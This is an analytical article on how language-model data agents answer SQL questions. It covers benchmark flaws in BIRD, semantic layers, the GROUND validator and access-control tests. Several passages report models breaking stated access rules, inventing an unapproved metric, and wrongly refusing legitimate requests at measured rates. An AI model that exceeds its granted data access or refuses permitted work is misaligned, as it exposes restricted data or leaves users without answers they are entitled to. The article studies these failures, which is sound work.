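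Some of the hints are wrong too. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its hint and reference query both use "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. A model that follows the hint can match the official answer with the wrong enrolment figure, and a model that correctly leaves out kindergarten may be marked wrong. Some of the improvement that Li and colleagues measured could therefore come from hints that led models to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Nobody has measured how much, and the scores in the table above come from BIRD's hidden test set, which Jin and Zhu could not audit.

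The errors also distort comparisons between systems. Jin and Zhu took 100 BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that had problems, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Another system fell from second place to eleventh. Small differences on BIRD's leaderboard are therefore very weak evidence that one system is better than another.

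### Are clear tables enough?

In MotherDuck's *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?*, Jacob Matson argues that most companies don't need a formal semantic layer if their tables are well organised. Matson tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on BIRD's Mini-Dev questions without giving the models definitions or column descriptions, and reported 94% to 95% accuracy. MotherDuck sells a data warehouse, so it benefits if companies decide that a good database is all they need.

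Matson's models could do more than those in the Cube study. They typically made six or seven tool calls per question, which they could use to inspect the tables, try a query and revise it after seeing the result. This let them learn from the data itself, for instance which codes a column contained.

The way Matson scored the answers matters even more. He used 151 questions to develop the scoring and the other 349 to check it. He then relaxed the rules in stages:

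| An answer counts as correct if it… | 151 development questions | 349 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| matches the official result exactly | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| or matches Matson's corrected answer | 73.1% | 58.5% |
| or differs only in format, such as rounding or extra columns | 78.8% | 65.5% |
| or satisfies a language model judge | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Correcting the answer key was reasonable, because Matson found 49 wrong reference queries among the 151 development questions, in line with the audits. He didn't correct the key for the test questions, which explains why the second row hardly improves on those questions.

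The last step, which added 29 points on the test questions, is harder to accept. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the models being tested, and it approved an answer if the query seemed to answer the question. Many of the answers it approved had fewer or more rows than the official result because the model had interpreted the question more narrowly or broadly. For example, if a user asks for all the schools in a district, an answer could pass whether or not it included charter schools.

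This standard can't detect the errors that definitions are meant to prevent. A judge that accepts any defensible reading could approve $1,000, $920 or $770 as the shop's "revenue", although the shop means only one of them. Matson's result is good evidence that current models can write sensible SQL for a small, clear database, but not that they will choose the reading a particular company uses.

Matson also added a description to every column and found that accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on the development questions and 0.2 on the test questions. Here, too, the scoring hides part of any benefit, because a description that helps a model choose correctly between two defensible readings can't raise its score if the judge accepts either. Accuracy was also already near 95%, which left little room for improvement.

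The effect also varied between databases. The descriptions raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the debit card payments database, which has the most confusing schema, but lowered it by 2.9 points on the California schools database, whose schema uses clearer names. Matson suggests that the models could already interpret the schools tables and that the descriptions were a distraction. These results fit his advice to document only the confusing parts, although the differences between databases are based on few questions.

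### Larger and messier databases

The databases in Matson's test have seven tables on average and at most 13. In a reply titled *The 7-Table Fallacy*, Axius SDC's chief executive, Timothy Cook, accepts that clear tables work well there but argues that few large companies have such tidy data. He describes a business that has acquired three others. One system's "revenue" column includes returns, another's excludes them and uses a year that starts in April, and a third system has a "net revenue" column that means the same as "revenue" in the first. Each name is clear enough, but a model that sees only the names can't tell that the numbers aren't comparable.

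That example is invented but realistic. Cook's statistics are less convincing. He contrasts Matson's 95% with 39.1%, which he says was the best score in a 2025 study on BIRD-Ent, a version of BIRD with thousands of columns and abbreviated names. But Matson's figure depends on a lenient judge. Under the strict rules, his models scored between 56% and 68%, so the gap may be much smaller than Cook suggests. Cook also has a commercial interest, because he is selling a system that stores definitions and units with the data.

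Elkholy, Eckmann and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the software company SAP make a similar criticism in *DoubleAgent*. They observe that models have almost mastered benchmarks such as BIRD, but that these benchmarks assume the schema is descriptive enough to understand without background knowledge. Real company databases often have field names that nobody could interpret without knowing the business.

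Clearer tables can solve part of this problem, as dbt Labs found when remodelling its insurance data improved direct SQL. Renaming a column makes it easier to find, and a new table can contain a revenue column that already leaves out refunds. Somebody still has to decide that revenue leaves out refunds, and when a data team builds that decision into a table, the table does part of a semantic layer's job. In MotherDuck's *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL*, adding text descriptions based on past queries also raised accuracy on the company's own warehouse, by up to 16%.

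### Does the model read the definitions?

A definition helps only if the model reads it. In the Cube study, the whole document was in the prompt, whereas many agents have to look definitions up. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge did no better than the models that had only the schema. They take this as a sign that definitions work better in the prompt than when the agent has to search for them, but they give no details, and the agent could have failed for other reasons.

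Matson found one possible reason in his later work on DABStep, a benchmark about payment fees. Its tables are simple, but its rules are complicated. One payment can match several fee rules, a blank field in a rule matches anything, and all the matching fees add up. He stored the rules as text that the model could look up, but a cheap model often wrote SQL without looking them up. The errors on one group of fraud questions disappeared when he moved the relevant rule into the prompt.

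Putting everything in the prompt wasn't the best solution either. MotherDuck reports these results for three ways of delivering the rules:

| Delivery | Accuracy on DABStep |
|---|---|
| Software searches for passages similar to the question | about 88% |
| Most of the rules go into the prompt, with others built into the database | 93% |
| The model browses short summaries and opens the full text it needs | 100% |

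Matson developed these versions one after another and tuned the last one to the test questions, so the table doesn't give a fair estimate of how much the method of delivery matters. He also warns that the final text suits the model he used, and that another model might need different rules in its prompt.

MotherDuck's *Do AI Agents Need a Semantic Layer?* (2026) describes a better design for comparing SQL snippets with Malloy. One model prepared the definitions from a manual and 26 example questions, and a cheaper model then answered about 400 other questions. In the accompanying talk, however, the presenters link SQL's perfect score to Gemini 3 Flash, the model from Matson's earlier run, so some of the questions behind that score may not have been new to the system.

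## What changes when the definitions are enforced by checks?

Software checks can make sure that a query contains every condition a company requires, such as a filter that leaves out unfinished repairs, but not that it answers the user's question. A model that writes poor SQL is still inaccurate when its queries are checked. In the main test of such checks, much of the improvement probably came from information that only the checked system received.

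### How GROUND checks a query

GROUND, the system that Pillai built, combines definitions as text with a validator. It handles each question in four steps:

1. Software puts the approved metrics, dimensions and joins into the model's prompt, along with a glossary of ambiguous terms, undefined metrics and conventions for dates. It also adds the access rule for the person asking, such as a restriction to dealers in the West region.
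2. The model writes SQL or declines. If it declines, it gives a reason, for example that the metric is undefined or that the question needs clarification.
3. Code checks the SQL against the rules below.
4. If the code finds violations, it sends the model a list of them. The model then corrects the query or declines, with up to three revisions.

| Check | What the query must do |
|---|---|
| Tables | Use only tables and columns that exist |
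| Formula | Use the approved formula for the metric |
| Joins | Link tables only in approved ways |
| Grain | Count each repair order once, even if it has several lines |
| Filters | Include every filter the metric requires |
| Access | Include the user's access rule without widening it |
| Cost | Limit the dates if the question names a period, and avoid requesting every column of a large table |

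The procedure resembles the ontology check by Allemang and Sequeda, but it also covers metrics and access rights.

Pillai tested GROUND on an invented database of car dealers. In one question, a manager for the West region asks, "What was service revenue last month?" The approved formula adds up what customers paid for labour and parts. In simplified form, the query also needs these conditions:

```sql
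WHERE closed_on BETWEEN '2026-06-01' AND '2026-06-30'
  AND repair_order_status = 'CLOSED'
  AND customer_type = 'RETAIL'
  AND line_status = 'POSTED'
  AND dealer_status = 'ACTIVE'
  AND region IN ('West')
```

When Claude Opus 4.8 received only the schema, it used the right formula and the right month but left out the other five conditions, so its total covered every region and customer type. The manager would have seen an ordinary dollar figure with no sign of a mistake. GROUND's query included all six conditions.

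### The 100-question test

Of the 100 questions, 82 called for a query and 18 for a refusal or a clarifying question. Pillai gave the same questions to several systems, all using Opus 4.8. One had only the schema, and another also had the definitions as text, much like the models in the Cube study.

| | Direct SQL | Definitions as text | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0% | 50% | 95% |
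| Missing a required filter | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Access violation | 78% | 35% | 0% |
| Wrong grain | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Unapproved join | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Correct refusal or clarification | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| Tokens per question | 2,140 | 6,102 | 10,714 |

In the second row, Opus 4.8 never left out a required filter once it could read which filters each metric needed, so the checks didn't reduce that error any further. This is good news for companies that only want to write their definitions down.

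The 78% access violation figure for direct SQL probably overstates how often it exposed another dealer's data. GROUND's access check also requires the condition that excludes inactive dealers. A query without that condition fails both the filter check and the access check, even when the user is a national administrator with access to every active dealer.

GROUND missed four of the 82 queries. In one case, it returned the right numbers in a different layout. In the other three, the question didn't name a year, and GROUND used the current year while the reference query used 2025.

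GROUND used five times as many tokens as direct SQL and took 7.8 seconds per question instead of 6.1. Most of the extra tokens came from the long prompt, since few queries needed revision. Because the definitions are the same for every question, a company could reduce this overhead by caching that part of the prompt, but Pillai didn't measure by how much.

### Did the checks or the extra information make the difference?

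Pillai concludes that definitions alone don't protect restricted data and that a company needs an enforced access policy. However, the test changed two things at once. GROUND's prompt stated the access rule, and its code checked that the query followed it. The system with definitions as text was given the identity of the person asking but not what that person was allowed to see. Its 35% violation rate therefore doesn't show that a model would ignore a rule it was given. Testing that would have required another system that received the rule but had no checks.

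The model in GROUND usually seems to have followed the access rule without being forced to. Only nine of the 82 queries needed revision, so the other 73 passed every check, including the access check, on the first attempt. The system without the rule violated access on 35 questions. Stating the rule without enforcing it would apparently have reduced that to nine at most, and perhaps fewer, since some of the nine revisions may have been for other checks.

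The missing rule also accounts for some of the gap between 50% and 95% accuracy. If a query for the West manager adds up every region, it breaks the access rule and returns the wrong total. GROUND's prompt also included the approved joins and date conventions, which the other systems didn't receive.

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the access policy in the prompt and measured how often models broke it, which Pillai did not test. For each request, a model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The main tests restricted columns and operations in databases from three benchmarks, and a smaller study of 298 requests restricted rows, as GROUND does.

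| Share of requests with a violation | Rows | Columns, Spider | Columns, BIRD | Columns and operations, LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version | 50% | 34% | 50% | 45% |

The better models followed a stated rule most of the time, but did worse on the larger and more complicated databases. They also refused some legitimate requests. In the row study, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 9% and 10% of all requests, respectively.

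These rates don't transfer directly to GROUND. Fei and colleagues' models had to work out whether a question was allowed, whereas GROUND's prompt supplies the exact condition to add to the query. Adding a supplied condition is easier, and Opus 4.8 is a newer model. A stated rule would probably have removed most of the violations in Pillai's test. For salaries or medical records, though, even a 2% violation rate may be unacceptable, which is a good reason to have a check.

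### Should a validator control access?

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains how an administrator can make the database itself restrict which rows each user's queries return. If the West manager's account could read only West rows, even the query without a region filter would return only West revenue. This protection doesn't depend on the model or on a validator that has to recognise every way of writing the condition. But the agent has to connect with the manager's permissions, because a shared account with full access would bypass the restriction.

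Fei and colleagues also recommend enforcing access in the database, but they point out that enforcement alone doesn't give the user a useful answer. A blocked query may produce only an error. If the database silently leaves out forbidden rows, a manager who asks for national revenue may receive the West's figure and mistake it for the national one. The agent still needs the rule to refuse the request or label the answer.

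Hiding forbidden columns from the model doesn't solve this problem either. When Fei and colleagues removed them from the schema in the prompt, GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 13% to 27%. The model often wrote a query using the columns it could see when it should have refused.

Software can also apply the rule while the model is writing the query. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a method that tracks the model's position in the query and blocks any column the policy forbids there. The policy can depend on the column's role in the query, so it could let a query filter employees by salary without displaying anyone's salary.

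### What happens when the same checks also score the answers?

The code that sends GROUND's queries back for revision also scores the final ones, so a violation rate of zero mostly confirms that the software works as designed. If the code fails to recognise a violation during revision, it will also miss it when scoring.

Pillai ran all the reference queries through the checks, and none failed. This shows that the checks accept those correct queries, but not that they catch every incorrect one. Software generated 70 of the 100 reference queries from the same semantic layer that GROUND used, so a mistake in a definition could appear in both GROUND's answer and the reference answer.

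To address this, Pillai repeated the test on US government vehicle safety data containing 271,718 consumer complaints. Each manufacturer's analyst could see only complaints about that manufacturer, while a regulator could see them all. The rule wasn't always obvious from the data. For example, an analyst at Ford needed complaints about both Ford and Lincoln cars. The reference queries for the 40 questions were written by hand, without the semantic layer.

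GROUND returned the correct values for every query in the first run and for 97% in each of three later runs. Direct SQL scored 65%, and definitions as text scored 68%. The objection about scoring does not apply to these figures, because they come from comparing results with handwritten answers and not from GROUND's checks.

These results are open to the same objection about unequal information, since again only GROUND received the access rule. The system given definitions as text got 32% of the queries wrong and violated the access rule on 33% of the questions, so the missing rule could account for nearly all of its wrong answers.

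### What can pass the checks and still be wrong?

A user asked an earlier version of GROUND for gross profit in the fourth quarter of 2025. The query passed every check but returned an empty result, because it filtered for "Q4 2025" and the database stored the quarter as "2025-Q4". Pillai fixed this by adding a rule about dates to the semantic layer, and GROUND then answered the same question correctly. The rule is sensible, but the final score includes this question, which Pillai had already used to improve the system.

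QueryProof, the agent that looks up business terms in a semantic layer, also checks queries before and after running them. Lee measured how often wrong answers pass these checks. The checks accepted all 140 queries that Lee knew to be correct. Passing made an answer more likely to be right, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a second set of questions.

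The checks in both systems cover specific requirements, and a query can meet all of them and still answer a different question.

| What someone wants to know | Can code check it? |
|---|---|
| Does the query leave out inactive dealers? | Yes, by looking for the condition |
| Does it stay within the user's region? | Yes, if the access rule is correct |
| Does it count repair orders instead of their lines? | Yes, if someone has declared the grain |
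| Has the company defined this metric? | Only if the code can match the user's words to a definition |
| Did the user want service revenue or total revenue? | No, unless the question says so |

The last two rows require judgment about language. A validator can compare a query with the definition of service revenue, but the model first has to decide whether the user wants service revenue.

### Harder questions and weaker models

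Pillai also wrote 40 adversarial questions about the vehicle data. Sixteen asked for plausible metrics that the company had not defined, such as an "injury rate" or a "complaint severity index". The glossary's list of undefined metrics didn't include them, so the model had to notice that they weren't among the approved metrics. Other questions used names such as "Chevy", which the database stores as "CHEVROLET", or tried to get around the access rule.

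Pillai ran GROUND three times with each of four models. GROUND never left out a required filter or violated an access rule, but its other results varied a lot. In this table, "without definitions" means the average of the results from direct SQL and from a system that searched for relevant table descriptions.

| Model | Correct values without definitions | Correct values with GROUND | Wrong or invented metric without definitions | Wrong or invented metric with GROUND |
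|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% | 55% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% | 48% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% | 70% | 4% |

GROUND greatly reduced the use of wrong or invented metrics with every model. But it didn't help GPT-5.2 return more correct values, and Llama did slightly worse with it.

A validator can detect a missing filter, but the model still has to write a query that runs. With GROUND, Llama produced an executable query for only 63% of the questions that needed one, compared with 95% without definitions. Pillai suggests that the long prompt made the task harder for Llama. The lower rate also makes the zero violations less impressive, because a system that returns fewer queries has fewer chances to break a rule.

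Llama did better on the 40 ordinary questions, where GROUND got 75% of the values right. The systems without the checks scored between 53% and 68% across all four models. So the checks don't always reduce accuracy, but they can't replace the ability to write SQL. With a compiled layer, a weak model wouldn't have to write the SQL itself.

It is also unclear how much the weaker models needed the checks. For the adversarial questions, Pillai compares GROUND only with systems that had no definitions. The results don't show whether Llama would have included the required filters after just reading them, as Opus 4.8 did.

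### Why did the strongest model invent a growth metric?

One adversarial question asked for the "year-over-year change" in complaints, which the semantic layer didn't define. Opus 4.8 should have declined, but in all three runs it wrote its own formula comparing each year with the one before.

The number of complaints was an approved metric, but calculating its growth involves choices that nobody had approved. Suppose there were 100 complaints in all of 2025 and 55 in the first half of 2026. A formula that compares the two calendar years gives a 45% fall, although complaints are arriving slightly faster than before. A company could define growth as a comparison of the same months in each year, but until it does, the model has no approved formula to use.

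GROUND's code could reject a metric by name if that name was on its list of undefined metrics. "Year-over-year change" wasn't on the list, and the query may have looked valid because it could contain the approved formula for counting complaints. Adding the term would fix this case, but nobody can list every metric users might request.

Models also have difficulty declining to answer questions that don't involve databases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they shouldn't answer definitively, such as unclear questions or ones based on a false premise. Training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. These results cover models available by mid-2025, but Opus 4.8's repeated mistake shows that the problem still existed a year later.

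Lee's QueryProof uses rules instead of the model to decide when to decline a question. It declines if the requested dates lie outside the data, a filter value doesn't exist, or a term matches no metric, dimension or column. In the final test, it correctly declined 7 of 16 unanswerable questions, while a larger model without the rules declined none.

QueryProof returned no wrong numbers for the questions it could legitimately answer, but it answered 13 others that it should have clarified or refused. It also needlessly declined 12 questions. Its rules apply only to wording that someone has recorded. On 32 ordinary questions, QueryProof and the larger model each got half right. Lee's rules helped mainly by preventing unjustified answers, though they also caused some extra refusals.

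### Can a second model judge the query?

A second model can assess meaning, which fixed code can't, but it brings back the uncertainty that the checks were meant to remove. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, had one model write SQL and another decide whether the query complied with an access policy. On BIRD databases, GPT-4o-mini refused 76% of forbidden requests when it did both jobs in one step, and 95% when a separate step checked the query. But more than a fifth of the two-step system's refusals were mistaken. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so current ones may do better.

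In *Reflect-SQL* (2026), a model scores each query for its column names (C), grain (G), joins (J) and logic (Q). Software combines the scores into a weighted total, in essence

S = w_c C + w_g G + w_j J + w_q Q,

and sends the query back if S is below a threshold. A total like this can hide a serious error. Suppose the four weights are equal, each score runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.7. A query with perfect columns, joins and logic but a score of 0 for grain gets 0.75 and passes, even if it counts some orders twice. GROUND avoids this because a single violation is enough to send a query back.

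Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google propose translating the SQL back into ordinary language to check that it matches the request. This could reveal that a query calculates sales when the user asked for profit, but it would be less useful for the West manager's question. The faulty query translates roughly as "what customers paid for labour and parts in June", which sounds like a reasonable description of last month's service revenue. A second model would need the company's definition and the access rule to detect the missing conditions.

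## Can agents write the definitions themselves as models improve?

Agents can already write much of the documentation around a metric definition, such as notes on which tables join and how a column stores its values. They can often work out a convention that a company's employees already follow. If employees follow several conventions, or none, somebody has to choose one, and even a better model can only suggest one. Companies that have compared machine-written definitions with curated ones report mixed results.

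### What do stronger models still get wrong?

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems built on human expertise. If this argument applies to data agents, companies that write definitions today may be doing work that a later model will make unnecessary.

Patel, Jha and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford tested part of this idea in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026). They compared general coding agents, which have only a model, a terminal and files, with agents that experts designed for data questions. They used OpenAI's o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026). The agents answered questions from two benchmarks. TAG-Bench combines calculation with general knowledge, and DAB requires several steps over data scattered across different databases.

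With o3, the purpose-built agent was more accurate than the coding agent on TAG-Bench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding agent was clearly ahead on both TAG-Bench and DAB. On DAB, switching from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the coding agent's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points and cut the number of steps it needed by about three quarters. The TAG-Bench comparison may favor the coding agent, because Patel and colleagues had to approximate its rival, whose developers haven't released all their code. On DAB, they ran the rival system in full.

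They then sorted the coding agent's failures into five categories. The examples here apply the categories to the shop.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread the task or used a poor substitute | Reporting orders placed as "revenue" |
| Wrong source, table, column or metric | Reading an abandoned copy of the orders table |
| Wrong entity, key or identifier | Treating two customers with the same name as one |
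| Wrong filter, calculation or ranking | Forgetting to limit the total to last month |
| Technical failure | Running a script that crashes |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the first three categories accounted for more than 60% of the failures. Technical failures had become less common as the models improved. The total number of failures also fell, so that share doesn't mean the newer model misreads more questions than o3 did.

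GPT-5.6 Sol also assigned the categories, and Patel and colleagues report no check by people. A model that misread a question may not detect its mistake. A semantic layer also wouldn't fix everything in the first three categories, since an agent could avoid some of these mistakes by looking at the data more carefully.

### Can an agent write useful notes for itself?

Patel and colleagues next had GPT-5.6 Sol write notes based on records of its own work on 12 sample questions, one from each group of databases. The records included which answers were wrong. The researchers then added the notes to the prompt for 42 other questions about the same databases.

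They tried several kinds of notes. GEPA, in the last row, is a program that improves a prompt by trial and error.

| Notes | Size | Time to build | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to improve accuracy | 2.5 KB | 2.7 minutes | $1.09 |
| Written to save time | 2.3 KB | 2.6 minutes | $1.13 |
| Written to describe the databases | 162 KB | 57 minutes | $9.60 |
| Written with GEPA to improve accuracy | 7.6 KB | 23 minutes | $12.16 |

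The short accuracy notes raised the score by 19 points, or about eight of the 42 questions. The database description was more than 60 times as long and reduced the time the agent spent exploring tables, but accuracy fell slightly. Patel and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied on the description too much, or that the description fitted the 12 sample questions too closely.

They conclude from these results that software built to make up for weak reasoning will disappear, while stored knowledge about a company's data will remain valuable. The experiment supports the second claim less well than it seems to. The researchers did not allow the successful notes to name any dataset, so those notes contain general working rules, such as trying a join on a few records first or looking for ties before listing the top results. A later model might follow such rules without being reminded.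 The notes that did contain knowledge of the data lowered accuracy.

For *Data Agents Need a Map*, Koutras, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in November with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They merged DAB's databases into one collection of 2,854 tables. Software and a language model then labelled the columns, described each table and recorded which columns shared values. The agent answered 104 questions three times each, with and without this information.

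Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of 53.2% with or without the descriptions, but the agent read 21% to 31% fewer tokens when it had them. In some cases the descriptions also prevented a silent error. One question required joining support cases to customer accounts, but only 55% of the identifiers matched because some began with a # sign. A simple join returned a result but silently dropped the rest. The stored description included an example of the mismatch, and all three runs that looked it up removed the sign. Only one of the three runs without the descriptions did so.

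Koutras and colleagues argue against having agents work everything out from scratch for each question. Their results support this argument on cost, but don't yet show that machine-written descriptions make answers more accurate overall.

### How did PyDough get a perfect score?

A test from September 2026 seems to show that a company can do without hand-written definitions. Muller-Molina had DeepSeek Pro answer dbt Labs' 11 insurance questions 20 times each on the original tables, using PyDough, a query language from the software company Bodo. He reports that all 220 answers were correct. In dbt Labs' own test, direct SQL scored 64.5% on those tables.

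The pipeline prepares a description of the database once, before anyone asks a question:

1. Software reads the schema and records the tables, columns and relationships.
2. It collects statistics on each column, such as the number of missing values, the range and the most common entries.
3. A language model turns each column's statistics into a short description and a longer one.
4. Software indexes the stored values, so that it can match a name in a question to the column that contains it.

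For each question, the model drafts a query five times to identify the relevant columns, then writes three final candidates in PyDough, which a compiler turns into SQL. If the results differ, the model chooses among them. The process takes about 11 model calls and costs 1.5 cents per question.

People supplied the PyDough language, the compiler, the design of this procedure and a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt contains general rules, such as not adding columns the user didn't request. Nobody wrote metrics for the insurance data. The pipeline also had to recover the link between people and policies, because four of the questions depend on it and the schema doesn't fully describe it.

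That is an achievement, but it mostly concerns how the tables fit together. Column statistics could show that the shop's refunded column contains "yes" and "no", but not whether the finance department subtracts refunds from revenue. The 11 questions behind the perfect score don't test for that kind of knowledge, because they name the quantities to calculate.

The score also needs some caution. Bodo has an interest in the result, the questions were already public, and Muller-Molina doesn't report DeepSeek Pro's score without the descriptions or the vote among candidates. The pipeline produced an average of 11 different queries per question over the 20 runs, and all of them returned the official answer. But the original benchmark's tables have only a couple of rows each, so different queries can easily return the same answer by chance, as some apparently did in Ai's study.

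### What does OpenAI's agent learn from code, and what from people?

Large companies have a harder problem than the insurance benchmark. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a system that serves a platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 users. Many of its tables look alike, and some include logged-out users while others don't. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 in January 2026, draws on six sources of context:

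| Source | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column types, links between tables and common joins | The database and past queries |
| Human annotations | Business meaning and known pitfalls | Experts' notes |
| Code enrichment | Grain, exclusions and how often a table changes | OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which reads the code that builds the table |
| Institutional knowledge | Launches, code names and official metric definitions | Company documents and chat |
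| Memory | Corrections and filters that are hard to guess | Users and past conversations |
| Runtime context | What a table contains now | Live queries |

Xu and colleagues say that a table's "true meaning lives in the code that produces it". This is largely right about the table's contents. If the code removes traffic from other companies' products, Codex can find that out and check again whenever the code changes, while an expert's note might be out of date. But Codex can't tell from the code whether a manager who asks about "users" wants that traffic included. For such questions, it relies on experts' notes and on the metric definitions in company documents, both of which people wrote.

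Memory combines the two. In one case the agent couldn't find the right filter for an experiment, because the filter depended on exact text defined elsewhere. After someone corrected it, the agent could save the correction for later questions. It asks before saving anything, and users can edit what it saves.

Xu and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so it's unclear from their account which of the six sources matters most. In one example, a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator took the agent more than 22 minutes without memory and 82 seconds with it. To test the agent, employees write the correct SQL for important questions by hand, so even a system that extracts so much automatically depends on people to specify what a correct answer is.

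### What raised Anthropic's scores?

*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), an account by the company's data team, gives more numbers. Anthropic sells the model it describes and ran all the tests on its own data. But it also reports several changes that failed, which makes the account more useful than most.

| Change | Effect on Anthropic's test questions |
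|---|---|
| Adding "skills" | From at most 21% correct to more than 95% |
| Having a model write the metric definitions | Worse than a smaller set curated by people |
| Letting Claude search thousands of past queries | Less than one point in either direction |
| Having a second agent challenge each answer | 6% more accurate, with 32% more tokens and 72% more delay |
| Adding more and more detail to the documents | Three declines in a row |
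| Leaving the skills without active maintenance | From about 95% to about 65% within a month |

A skill is a folder of text files that Claude opens when it needs them. Anthropic's main skill requires Claude to try the company's semantic layer first and, if the layer doesn't cover the question, to turn to about 30 reference files that describe approved tables, their grain and common mistakes. The increase from 21% therefore combines the effects of definitions, documentation and help in finding the right source. The team also tests edits to the skills on the same questions and aims for a score near 100%, so the 95% score partly reflects tuning.

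The second row is the most direct evidence on whether agents can write definitions. Anthropic had a language model generate metrics from raw tables and records of past queries. The results looked plausible, but they "encoded the very ambiguities we were trying to eliminate". That would be expected if analysts had calculated the same metric in different ways. A model that learns from the shop's old queries will find some that add up all orders and others that leave out refunds, and it may turn either into an official-looking definition. Anthropic doesn't report how large the loss was or which model wrote the definitions, so a newer one might do better.

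The experiment with past queries suggests that access to more information isn't always enough, because Claude can have the right precedent and not recognise it. The team confirmed that Claude had read the files before answering. For about 80% of the questions it got wrong, the answer was in those files, but Claude was no more likely to improve on these questions than on the others. Anthropic now uses old queries as source material for its reference documents.

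The company recommends that Claude draft the documentation and that a person take responsibility for each definition. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. An employee asked whether a dashboard included a new category of usage. Claude found that it didn't, drafted a correction, and applied it after a data scientist approved it.

Other developers divide the work in a similar way. *UniDataAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts an ontology under instructions from experts, who then review selected parts. The system answered 95.0% of real business questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for one that searched documents. This comparison shows the value of an ontology over document search, but it doesn't test whether the experts' review made a difference. *AgentOnto* describes building an ontology from data, documents and example tasks,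 and updating it when feedback reveals a missing or incorrect definition.

### Discovering a convention and deciding on one

A model can test some conventions against the data. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of a results table, like those used in motorcycle racing, with a final_time column. A user wants to count the races that the winner won by at least five seconds. The column might contain each rider's full time or the gap behind the winner.

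The system keeps both readings and checks the first two places in a few races. In one, the winner's entry is 25:38.426 and the runner-up's is +1.430, so the second entry must be the gap to the winner. The system saves this finding for later questions.

Lee and colleagues found that their method beat three others on all three benchmarks. With GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 55.2% on questions from a real hospital, so even discoverable conventions are hard for a small model. But a stronger model with enough time could in principle find every such convention, because the data contains the answer.

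Revenue is different, because $1,000, $920 and $770 are all correct totals of something. The evidence has to come from what people at the company do or say:

| Situation at the shop | What a model can do |
|---|---|
| Every finance report leaves out refunded and unshipped orders | Discover the convention and write it down |
| Sales reports show $1,000 and finance reports show $770 | Describe both conventions and ask which one applies |
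| The shop starts a subscription and wants to count "active subscribers" | Propose whether to include free trials, and wait for someone to decide |

By June 2026, Snowflake's employees had written semantic views, the company's name for its curated definitions, for less than 5% of its 9,685 tables. Snowflake therefore built Cortex Sense, which gathers context automatically from past queries, reports and existing definitions. During internal testing, the system found dozens of definitions of daily active users and asked staff, who explained which definition belonged to which team.

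Software found the definitions, a task few people would have had the patience for. The staff linked the definitions to teams, which the system hadn't been able to do. Even then, nobody had to decide on one definition for the whole company. If the chief executive wanted a single figure for daily active users, somebody would have to choose among the dozens of definitions or write a new one.

Snowflake reports that Cortex Sense raised accuracy from 24.1% to 86.3% on a set of hard questions about its own data. On an earlier set, it matched the hand-written semantic views and then outperformed them where definitions were out of date or missing. Cortex Sense builds on definitions that people have already approved, gives them priority and asks about conflicts. Anthropic's experiment, whose result looks like the opposite of Snowflake's, started from raw tables and query logs. Snowflake sells the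 product, and it doesn't say whether the questions it used to correct the system were separate from the benchmark questions.

Cortex Sense also ranks conflicting evidence by relevance, authority, popularity and freshness. Popularity is a sensible guide to joins, because a join that appears in 500 working queries is probably valid, but it is a weaker guide to metrics. If 40 old sales dashboards at the shop show $1,000 and one recent finance memo defines revenue as $770, the memo may be the only authoritative source.

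### Do the newest models find unwritten facts?

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in September 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It used a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers and simulated the software the company uses for sales, support and recorded calls. When the question or a company document stated every rule, and the agents could run code, the four strongest models each answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly.

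The researchers then wrote eight questions that depend on a fact that isn't written in any document. In one, a customer's contract lists a service credit of zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer had reported an urgent problem, up to 15. The customer had done so in four months, so the correct credit is 15%.

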